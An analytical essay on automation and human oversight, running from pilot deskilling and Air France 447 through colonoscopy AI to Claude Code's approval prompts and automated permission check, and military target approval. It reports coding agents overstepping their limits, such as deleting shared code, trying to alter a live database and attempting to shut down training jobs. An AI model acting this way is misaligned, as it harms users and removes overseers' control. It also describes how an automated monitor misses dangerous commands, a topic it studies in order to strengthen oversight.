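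Bainbridge argued from other people's studies and did not measure how much skill operators lost. She suspected that the operators of her day were still relying on what they had learned before automation, and that their successors would have nothing similar to draw on. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most operator training, because people would so rarely have to step in.

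### Air France 447

An Airbus A330 that left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. Searchers took almost two years to recover its flight recorders. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, describes the flight's last minutes almost second by second.

The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The one flying was 32 and had 2,936 hours of experience, less than half as much as his colleague. At 2:10 a.m., with the autopilot holding the aircraft at 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings dropped suddenly and the autopilot disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Pilots recover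 from a stall by lowering the nose.

At this point, the aircraft would have stayed nearly level if the pilots had only made small corrections to keep the wings even. Instead, the co-pilot pulled the nose up to 11 degrees, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, his colleague said "we've lost the speeds". He read out some of the warning messages, noticed the climb and told the co-pilot several times to go down. The co-pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

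After about 30 seconds, the speed display on the left was correct again. After 46 seconds, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The co-pilot applied full thrust and pulled the nose up further, and the aircraft reached about 38,000 feet before it began to fall. When the captain returned, just over a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was dropping at 10,000 feet a minute.

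Around then the stall warning stopped, although the stall had become worse. The computers were designed to reject readings of the wings' angle to the airflow, which the warning depended on, when the measured speed was below 60 knots. Later, when the co-pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to cause the problem. He responded at least twice by pulling up. None of the three pilots had mentioned a stall by the time the aircraft hit the sea, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

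The aircraft obeyed the controls throughout, and the pilots had full authority over it. But they didn't understand what was happening, and they had less than a minute before the aircraft left the range in which it could fly safely.

The investigators attributed much of this to training. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude, or handling a failure of the speed readings there. They had experienced stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at about 10,000 feet, when they knew a stall was coming. The cockpit displays also contributed. The crew received no message that the speed readings disagreed, and no display showed the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. The guidance bars that show a pilot where to point the nose disappeared and then came back, at times indicating that the pilot should climb.

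Reliance on automation contributed to several of the causes that investigators listed, though they did not list it as a cause itself. Airline pilots did not fly by hand at cruising altitude because the autopilot did it, and Air France's training had not given them that practice. The computers normally prevent stalls, so the co-pilot may have believed that the aircraft could not stall. But the crash is weaker evidence of fading skill than people often assume, because these pilots had never learned the skill they needed most. Other crews whose speed readings failed had also skipped the emergency procedure and doubted the stall warning, but they had stayed close to their intended flight paths.

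In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter, overturning their 2023 acquittal, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The court held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026), and fined each the maximum of €225,000. Both companies are appealing. If the verdict stands, the blame will rest with the companies that built the aircraft and trained the crew. By contrast, Green feared that clerks with little control would be blamed when government algorithms failed.

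### Which skills pilots lose

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested what pilots forget by putting 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and taking away their automation piece by piece (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*). The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying. All had learned to fly on basic instruments, but only two still practised it even occasionally, and none practised navigating without the flight computer.

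The pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skills. During the arrival, with the autopilot and the guidance bars off, they left their assigned course on only one of 48 occasions. They missed an assigned speed on seven of 48, compared with four when the autopilot was flying, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

They did much worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves or work out which instrument was wrong.

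| Task | Error | Pilots who made it, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating without the flight computer | Did not set the correct final approach course | 4 |
| | Misjudged where to abandon the landing | 7 |
| | Went below the minimum altitude | 3 |
| | Did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |
| Faulty altimeter | Strayed from the assigned altitude | 12 |
| Faulty heading indicator | Strayed from the assigned heading | 6 |
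| All speed readings wrong | Flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning | 15 |

Only one pilot completed the navigation tasks without an error. The scenario in the last row resembles Air France 447, and the comparison is mildly reassuring. When the stall warning first went off, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose, and all but one eventually identified the fault. But only five added thrust, and half of the pilots set off the warning 4 to 13 times.

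The pilots had neglected both kinds of skill, so lack of practice alone can't explain why one lasted better. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment with the same pattern. After four months without flying, pilots could still handle the controls well but had trouble remembering procedures and recognising faults.

The simulator study can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because they hadn't taken the same tests years earlier and the study had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation. The researchers also switched off the system that normally announces instrument failures and told the second pilot not to volunteer help. The pilots whose minds wandered most had the most trouble with the false speed readings. They may have lost skill by not following what the automation did, or less able pilots may daydream more.

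If the pattern is general, it is a problem for anyone who expects to supervise a machine and step in when necessary. A supervisor mainly has to notice that something is wrong and work out what, and these skills seem to fade sooner than the ability to work the controls.

### Doctors with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happened at four Polish centres when doctors who had begun using such a system worked without it.

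The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true effect could be small.

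Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that each of the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They said the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, and called it "a genuine change in behavior".

That may be right, but the patients could have changed instead. If the centres tended to use AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, doctors would have found fewer in the rest even if their skill had not changed. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences they had recorded, but unrecorded differences could still have contributed to it. So could the season or some other change over time. A comparison group of doctors who never received AI, followed over the same months, would have helped rule out these explanations.

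Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the machine to mark a growth, and so searched less carefully when it was off. A habit like that might disappear after a few weeks without AI, or after a reminder, but the Polish figures can't show whether it did.

The result is not settled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on whether doctors keep their skills, the Polish one. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a prospective trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which included doctors with different levels of experience. Such a trial can be more informative because researchers decide what to measure before they know the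 results, and because it can test whether beginners gain from AI while experts lose.

The evidence for AI's benefits is much stronger. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, another 2026 review, reports that doctors in randomised trials have consistently found more adenomas with AI, especially very small ones, though it isn't yet clear that this prevents deaths from cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026) pooled trials and found that AI helps less experienced doctors too.

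A hospital can therefore come out ahead even if the Polish result is entirely correct. Suppose AI raises detection by *g* percentage points when it is on, and doctors do 6 points worse than before when it is off. If the hospital uses AI in a share *a* of examinations, average detection changes by

*ag* − 6(1 − *a*)

Patients are better off on average if the hospital uses AI in more than half of examinations when *g* is 6, or more than two-thirds when *g* is 3. A hospital that uses AI in nearly every examination gains the most, but would also be the worst prepared if the system failed or the supplier withdrew it.

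### People who supervise AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out many steps of a task by themselves, such as writing and testing a program. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to the people who supervise these agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer".

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The developers became so detached from the code that they found even simple faults hard to fix. The paper also cites early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, though this doesn't test whether someone can supervise an agent. Supervisors also get tired of approving requests, which makes them less careful even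 if they have lost no skill.

This evidence is suggestive but weaker than the evidence about pilots. It mostly shows that people pay less attention or take shortcuts while they use AI. To show a lasting loss of skill, researchers would have to test supervisors' unaided work before they started using agents and again a year or two later, and compare the changes with those in similar people who had not used agents. Such a study would be difficult now that so many developers use agents.

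Mitchell and colleagues raise another problem that pilots don't have. AI companies often train their systems on people's responses. If tired or deskilled supervisors approve bad work, the next system may learn from those approvals, which would make it harder to supervise.

### Why flying became safer anyway

Flying has become much safer as cockpits have been automated. In *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that the risk of a passenger dying in an airline accident or attack fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, weather radar and collision warnings also contributed, so automation doesn't explain all of the improvement. But any harm to safety from weaker pilot skills was small compared with the overall gain.

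Bainbridge could still be right that automation erodes pilots' skills. Suppose pilots have to rescue 100 flights per million and fail 1% of the time, so there is one crash per million flights. Automation then cuts the number of rescues needed to one per million, but pilots who are out of practice fail 10% of the time. There is now one crash per ten million flights, so flying is ten times safer even though pilots are ten times more likely to fail when needed.

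Airlines' safety record is less reassuring about AI that makes decisions for people, because an autopilot has no goals that could drift from the passengers' goals. If an AI adviser began to serve someone else's interests, people might need to take over all of its work at once, including the parts it did well, and accident statistics don't show whether they could.

Regulators responded to the loss of skill by requiring practice. The BEA recommended that Europe's aviation regulator require regular exercises in handling stalls by hand, including at high altitude. In the United States, a rule adopted in 2013 gave airlines until March 2019 to train pilots to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings and to recover from full stalls. American pilots also lose the right to fly on instruments if they haven't practised for six months, although they can go nearly two years without flying and still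 fly alone in good weather.

Practice is probably worth requiring, but more of the same training may not be enough. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher courses did no better than those who had not. The researchers suggest the courses may have covered only a few familiar failures. Pilots who expect an exercise learn the steps but not how to recognise when they need them.

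### What practice depends on

Airlines can require practice because their simulators behave much like the aircraft, and pilots learn of their mistakes immediately without hurting anyone. Decades of accident investigations have given instructors a long list of failures to rehearse. Aviation also has backup systems, and pilots at high altitude usually have more time to deal with a problem than drivers do, as Casner (2014) pointed out in a talk about automated cars, though Air France 447 was an exception.

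Licences matter because practice costs money and seldom benefits the person who pays for it. In the earlier example from Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal who notices that the agent's goals have changed gets 0.42 if she has kept her skill and 0.32 if she has lost it. If the chance of such a change is one in twenty each year, keeping the skill is worth about 0.005 a year to her, less than 1% of what she normally gets. A sensible principal would let the skill lapse if practice cost more than that. Passengers bear most of the loss in a crash, and an airline that trained its pilots more than its rivals did would have higher costs. A licence requirement makes every airline pay for the training.

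Hospitals could copy part of this. If AI raises the detection rate by 6 percentage points and doctors did one examination in ten without it, they would miss adenomas that AI would have helped them find in about six of every 1,000 patients. Patients should know about this risk. Doctors could avoid it by practising on recorded examinations in which experts had already marked the growths, but they would not get practice at steering the camera.

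Many jobs that people now hand to AI have no simulator. A minister who stops drafting policy can't rehearse a financial crisis and find out within the hour whether she handled it well. Bainbridge pointed out that even in a plant with a good simulator, nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. She recommended teaching operators general strategies for such cases and letting them run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be there at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual.

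An organisation could stop relying on AI even if the person on duty could not take over in an emergency, because it would have more time. A hospital could retrain its doctors over several months and accept worse results in the meantime, and an airline could do the same with its pilots. But they would need enough people who remember how to do the work, or at least know how to teach it, and these people retire. Casner and colleagues warn that their fairly hopeful result about hand-flying assumes that pilots once mastered it. The result might no longer hold if airlines taught new pilots less hand-flying because the autopilot does it so well.

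Practice can't help if no human ever had the skill. An AI might run a power grid by weighing thousands of measurements every second, or manage a supply chain too complex for any planner to follow. People could still switch the AI off, but they could not do its job. They could perhaps return to a simpler grid or a slower supply chain, but would have to give up whatever had come to depend on the AI.

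To address this problem, Bainbridge argued that if an operator has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and work at a speed he can follow, even if other methods would work better. For failures too fast for anyone to handle, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

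## Software developers who approve what they do not read

Claude Code, an AI program that writes and runs software for its users, used to ask for approval before almost every change, which kept it to a pace that a person could follow, as Bainbridge recommended. During 2026 its maker, Anthropic, shifted most of these approvals to other software.

Claude Code is a coding agent, so it acts on a computer instead of only suggesting code to copy. If a developer reports that a shop's checkout page shows the wrong total, the agent opens the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. It does much of this by issuing commands, short lines of text that the computer carries out immediately. A command may run a test, but it could also delete a folder or send customer records to the wrong place. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026)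 analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that users typically gave about four instructions per session, each of which set off around ten actions.

A permission prompt pauses the program before one of these actions. Claude Code displays the command and waits for the developer to approve it, refuse it or tell the program not to ask again about commands of that kind.

In principle, a developer using a coding agent is in a better position to decide than Cigna's doctors or the Polish clerks. The doctors did not open the patients' files, and the clerks had to justify every change. The developer can see the exact command and refuse it without giving a reason, and the agent obeys at once. But she has to review commands many times a day, usually while thinking about something else. Managers, lawyers and scientists now use Claude Code too, and many of them probably can't tell a harmless command from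 a dangerous one.

### How approval passed to software

At first, Claude Code asked for approval of every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but says it meant nobody could give the agent a long job and leave it unattended. Some developers turned off the approval prompts, so no one checked what the agent did.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. It attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people asked to approve many requests stop paying attention to them. Anthropic also kept a log of cases in which its agents did more than anyone had asked. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code, and another tried to alter a live database.

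Anthropic responded that month by offering auto mode, an optional automated check. Actions that only read files run without review, as do edits inside the project, which the developer can inspect and undo later. A second AI model reviews almost everything else before it runs. This model sees the developer's instructions and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve a command. If it blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the developer.

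In Anthropic's test on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The company said the check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed each action carefully, and that it was no substitute for careful review of important systems.

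On 1 July, a new version of Claude Code began letting the agent carry on if it asked for direction and the user did not answer within 60 seconds. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, called this a "misfeature". It made silence count as consent, which suits a user who trusts the agent and has gone to lunch, but not one who is still reading the question.

By August the approval rate had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). From 14 August, new sessions on several paid plans started with the automated check unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. By late September, a new version had made it the default more widely (Aleinikov, *Claude Code Modes Compared*, 2026). At the end of October, Anthropic began extending it to most of its other Claude apps. By early December, the check was the built-in default on every plan for anyone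 using a recent version in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*). A few actions still bring up a prompt, including some deletions of critical files, and users can return to approving actions by hand at any time.

The change of default took less away from people than these dates suggest, because many had already stopped approving commands one by one. Anthropic found that by June, half of active users of the terminal version had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and many of these rules would let through almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, and those users had no check on commands before the automated one.

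### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

A 97% approval rate does not show whether people read the commands they approved, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic tested this by planting an error and counting how many people caught it, the test that Kasneci and Kasneci recommend.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then ran the automated check on the same commands. We can use the totals it published to work out how often the testers and the check agreed.

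| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check blocked 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The same features seem to have made a command hard for both software and people to recognise as dangerous.

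Testers also became less careful as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The check worked equally well regardless of session length.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it run longer without stopping. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a deleted file would not have harmed them. A developer might read more carefully when a command could destroy a month of her own work. But she might also read less carefully if she has been clicking "approve" for a year and no researcher is watching her.

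Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which to use, and developers may approve actions by hand because they are working on something delicate, where mistakes cause more harm.

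The developer Simon Willison, who had predicted a disaster involving coding agents for 2026, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that constant requests for approval are "clearly not going to result in safe behavior". But he points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more confirmation from outside Anthropic. He prefers to run agents where they cannot reach any data or tools that could do harm. This would make approval matter much less, whoever gives it, but Anthropic says that such isolation takes a lot of work to maintain and breaks whenever the agent needs the internet.

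### What the experiment says about control

One reading of these results is that developers had very little control left to lose. They had nominal authority over every command but would have approved six out of seven dangerous ones. Someone who wants fewer deleted databases should prefer the automated check, and requiring human approval would mainly preserve the appearance of control.

The other reading, which can also be true, is that the check is safer per command but removes the person from the process. The check also lets agents do more, so the risk depends on the number of commands as well as the share of dangerous ones it misses. The testers let through 7.8 times as many dangerous commands as the check did. If agents took eight times as many actions because nobody had to approve them, and the same proportion were dangerous, about as many dangerous commands would get through as before.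 At the 17% miss rate from March, five times as many actions would be enough. Anthropic says that business customers who use the check complete about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of changes submitted for others to review. That is far less than a fivefold increase, but agents are also starting to work overnight and in groups.

Developers also lose a say in what counts as dangerous. The check applies more than twenty rules that Anthropic wrote. Users can edit them, but most people keep default settings, so the company decides a great deal about what happens on its customers' computers. The people who wrote Cigna's list and Poland's scoring formula had similar influence. Anthropic does better in one respect, because it has published how the check works and how often it fails. The Polish ministry kept its formula secret until a court ordered its release.

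The developer can take back her authority by pressing a key, which few of the other people in these cases could do. But she would then go back to reviewing prompts, and testers who did that caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Taking back her authority wouldn't help her much unless the prompts were fewer or better.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users had begun to supervise differently before the automated check existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's habits changed as they used Claude Code more. Newer users let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of their sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions (a turn is everything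 the agent does before it stops or the user steps in).

Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Beginners approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in if it goes wrong. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's article on the study, is more skeptical, noting that even experienced users do not interrupt the agent in more than 90% of turns.

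A rough calculation suggests that users who approve actions by hand and experienced users who have dropped the prompts step in about equally often. Suppose that three of the ten actions in a turn bring up a prompt, and that a user who approves by hand refuses 3% of prompts. She then refuses something in 1 − 0.97³, or about 9%, of turns. Experienced users interrupt at about the same rate, so 9% is not obviously low, and they have not necessarily given up influence by dropping the prompts. The result depends heavily on how many actions bring up a prompt.

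People's reasons for interrupting an agent matter more than how often they do it. According to Anthropic, about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they already had what they needed. If experienced users have similar reasons, they interrupt to add context or correct the agent in only about 3% of turns.

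Interrupting is also useless against some mistakes. If an agent spends twenty minutes rebuilding the wrong part of a program, a developer who interrupts after five can save most of that time. But if it deletes a customer database, she sees the command only after it has run. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its models took in other companies' products were irreversible. At the same rate, a Claude Code session with 40 actions would include at least one irreversible action about 27% of the time. The automated check could work well alongside a person who interrupts, because the software can stop sudden damage while she watches the direction of the work.

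For a developer who follows the work, this is probably better supervision rather than lost control, since she spends her attention where she can make a difference. But the interruption rate doesn't show how many users do follow the work. It may have risen only because experienced people attempt harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have overseen the agent less closely, or they may have had less to correct. Researchers could test oversight here too, as with the planted command, by having an agent set off in a plainly wrong direction and measuring how long its user takes to stop it.

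### What developers still decide

People take much more care over plans than over single actions. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of single actions. A plan covers something the developer cares about in words she can follow, and she sees it before the agent has done any of the work. A permission prompt may show her a line of symbols, and it may be one of forty she sees that day.

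In the 400,000 sessions, Anthropic estimated that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. An AI model made these estimates by reading the transcripts, so they are approximate. Users who knew their subject delegated more. An instruction from an expert led the AI to take about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice, and experts' sessions were about twice as likely to end in success that Anthropic could verify. These experts seem to delegate as a client does to a good builder, deciding what they want and leaving the method to the AI.

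The comparison is comforting only if the client's wishes are her own. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. They asked 50 professional analysts to study a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysis involved four decisions on which experts could reasonably disagree. Unknown to the analysts, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour for each decision, and the agent then made the best honest case for that option.

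The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's random preferences on the four decisions were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations. When the agent also favoured a particular recommendation, the extra effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. Yet more than half of the analysts felt the recommendation was more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices.

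None of these analysts made a mistake, because both options were defensible each time. Someone without a strong view may sensibly accept a good argument. But if every analyst uses the same agent, and it always leans the same way, they will tend to reach the same answer on questions that used to divide them. Their signatures will make it look as if 50 experts considered the matter independently. A developer who rejects 39% of plans might be in a similar position if the plans she accepts and the revised versions of those she rejects all reflect choices she never noticed.

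Expertise offers some protection. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same agent on a company's hiring test for data scientists. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid answers. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, but they finished less of the test, so an employer who counted finished tasks would have preferred the people who checked least.

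### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

The evidence that supervising agents erodes people's skills is still thin, but Mitchell and colleagues, writing in August 2026, make a stronger case that it tires them. A person who uses an agent has to do her own work while judging whether each of the agent's actions is safe, remembering the plan and guessing at later consequences. The agent produces text faster than she can read it. As she gets tired, she relies on quick impressions, such as whether an explanation sounds fluent.

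Testers caught less than a third as many planted commands late in a session as they did early on, which supports this part of the argument. But this doesn't show lasting damage. A developer who is careless after 50 prompts may be careful again the next morning, whereas a skill lost over two years would not return after a few days off.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to follow a plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. Their reply is reasonable, but the usage study suggests that some adaptation has already happened, because experienced users changed how they supervise without being told to.

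Another objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI reliably does what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this yet, and that companies train AI partly on the approval of users who may be too tired to judge. Anthropic's automated check suggests a more limited version of the objection. Software can take over the part of oversight that involves searching for dangerous commands, and do it better than people, even though the agent still makes mistakes.

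The paper recommends letting machines check whatever needs no judgement, so that reviewers can concentrate on the decisions that do, and showing reviewers a complete piece of work instead of each step. It also recommends giving them breaks, rotating them between tasks, and having someone who doesn't benefit from the work approve it. Employers could measure whether reviewers spend less time on each approval as the day goes on, but they could also use those records to punish slow workers. Cigna used scorecards that rewarded its doctors for speed, and a software company under pressure to ship could easily do the same.

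The automated check fits these recommendations only if developers use the attention it frees to oversee the work. A developer who uses that time to read plans and test finished work may have more control than she did when she was clicking "approve". If she starts three more agents instead, she will supervise more work and give each part less attention. Her employer will probably reward her for running more agents, at least until something goes wrong.

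### AI companies' own work

AI companies have gone further than most of their customers. Anthropic's figure for September 2026 was that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code, though this doesn't show who decided what the code should do. Anthropic staff told Willison that "almost every single person" there used the automated check. The check has prevented at least one expensive accident. Anthropic says that during a long session Claude tried to shut down a huge number of running programs, which would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of AI chips. Few reviewers could be relied on to catch such a command if it were the sixtieth they had approved that day.

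Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to the news site Decrypt. On this evidence, only about one change in eight at this leading AI company went through without human involvement.

But "steer" can mean very different things. An engineer who rejects two designs and rewrites the hardest part steers a change, and so does one who types a sentence and accepts the result. The figure would be 88% whether engineers worked like the first or the second. It could also fall either because AI needed less correction or because engineers stopped looking.

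The difference matters more at these companies than at most, because their code trains and tests the next generation of AI. An engineer who accepts a poorly designed safety test may make a later model look safer than it is, and may then rely on that model to help design the next test. Herdagdelen and colleagues warn that AI could settle decisions in "the research meant to keep AI safe and aligned" without the researchers noticing. If researchers at AI companies deferred to their agents as often as the 50 analysts did, many of the changes they directed would still follow the agents' preferences. The companies could check this by repeating the trial on their own staff, giving different researchers agents with opposing preferences and comparing their decisions.

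## Officers who approve targets chosen by machines

An officer who stops to examine a target may lose the chance to hit a missile launcher before it fires, while a developer who stops to read a command loses a few seconds. Armies therefore have a better excuse than most employers for hurrying the people who approve a machine's choices, although mistakes in approving targets do far more harm.

### Twenty seconds a name

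Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a program called Lavender in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (April 2024). They said the army had trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant, and anyone above a chosen threshold became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held 37,000 people.

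According to these officers, staff checked several hundred of the names about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender was right in 90% of cases. The army then let officers use the list without looking at the intelligence behind it. A senior officer the magazine calls B. said he spent 20 seconds on each name, dozens of times a day. He only made sure that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. He said he had "zero added value as a human". His check could not catch what he described as the most common mistake, which happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

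The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies this account. In a response to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. Under the procedure the IDF has published (2024, last updated October 2026), an analyst must examine the evidence independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. A commander then weighs the harm to civilians in each case before deciding whether to strike. But two of the magazine's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every junior militant, without weighing each case.

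The two sides agree that Lavender exists and that it connects data about militants. In November 2023, the military acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article in the AI Incident Database. In a lecture earlier that year, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. His description is hard to reconcile with the claim that the army doesn't try to predict who is a terrorist, although he was describing an operation in 2021 and also said that people make the final decisions.

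Nobody outside the Israeli military can settle the rest because, as RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out, testing the claims would require full access to the IDF's systems. Most of the denial concerns what the rules require, and Cigna and the Polish labour ministry also had rules under which a person made the decision. Several officers independently said that the check covered only the target's sex, which makes that claim fairly credible. The figure of 20 seconds has much less support, because it comes from B.'s description of his own work.

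If the figures are right, one officer could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. About 3,700 of those people would have been listed by mistake. B. said the army lowered the threshold on days without enough targets, so the real number may have been higher. A sample's 90% accuracy at one threshold is a poor guide to accuracy among the people a lower one adds, since the evidence against them is weaker.

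B. still defended the system, saying that he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine "did it coldly". He may be right that grieving officers would have chosen worse, which is a reason to have someone calmer check the names, but it doesn't explain why each check took 20 seconds. A hundred analysts working twelve-hour shifts could have spent an hour on every name and finished in a month.

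### The war with Iran

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, as O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, recounts. The military's own count was more than 1,250 after two days, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. By 6 April, the 38th day, it had passed 13,000, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). (CENTCOM is US Central Command, which ran the war.)

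American staff planned many of these strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says Maven reduces hours or days of planning to minutes. Anthropic's Claude works with Maven to pick out points of interest but does not directly create targets, according to The New York Times (2026).

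Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He did not say how many people reviewed targets, so any estimate of the time they had must assume a number. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology, write that an American army corps once used Maven to do with 20 people the work that took 2,000 in 2003. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes an earlier CSET report as saying that the ultimate goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour.

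The table shows how much time each decision would get if reviewers worked twelve hours a day and did nothing else.

| Situation | Reviewers | Time for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 decisions an hour | 1 | 3.6 seconds |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | 20 | 72 seconds |
| First day of the Iran war | 20 | 14 minutes |
| Average day of the Iran war | 20 | 42 minutes |
| First day of the Iran war | 200 | 2 hours 24 minutes |

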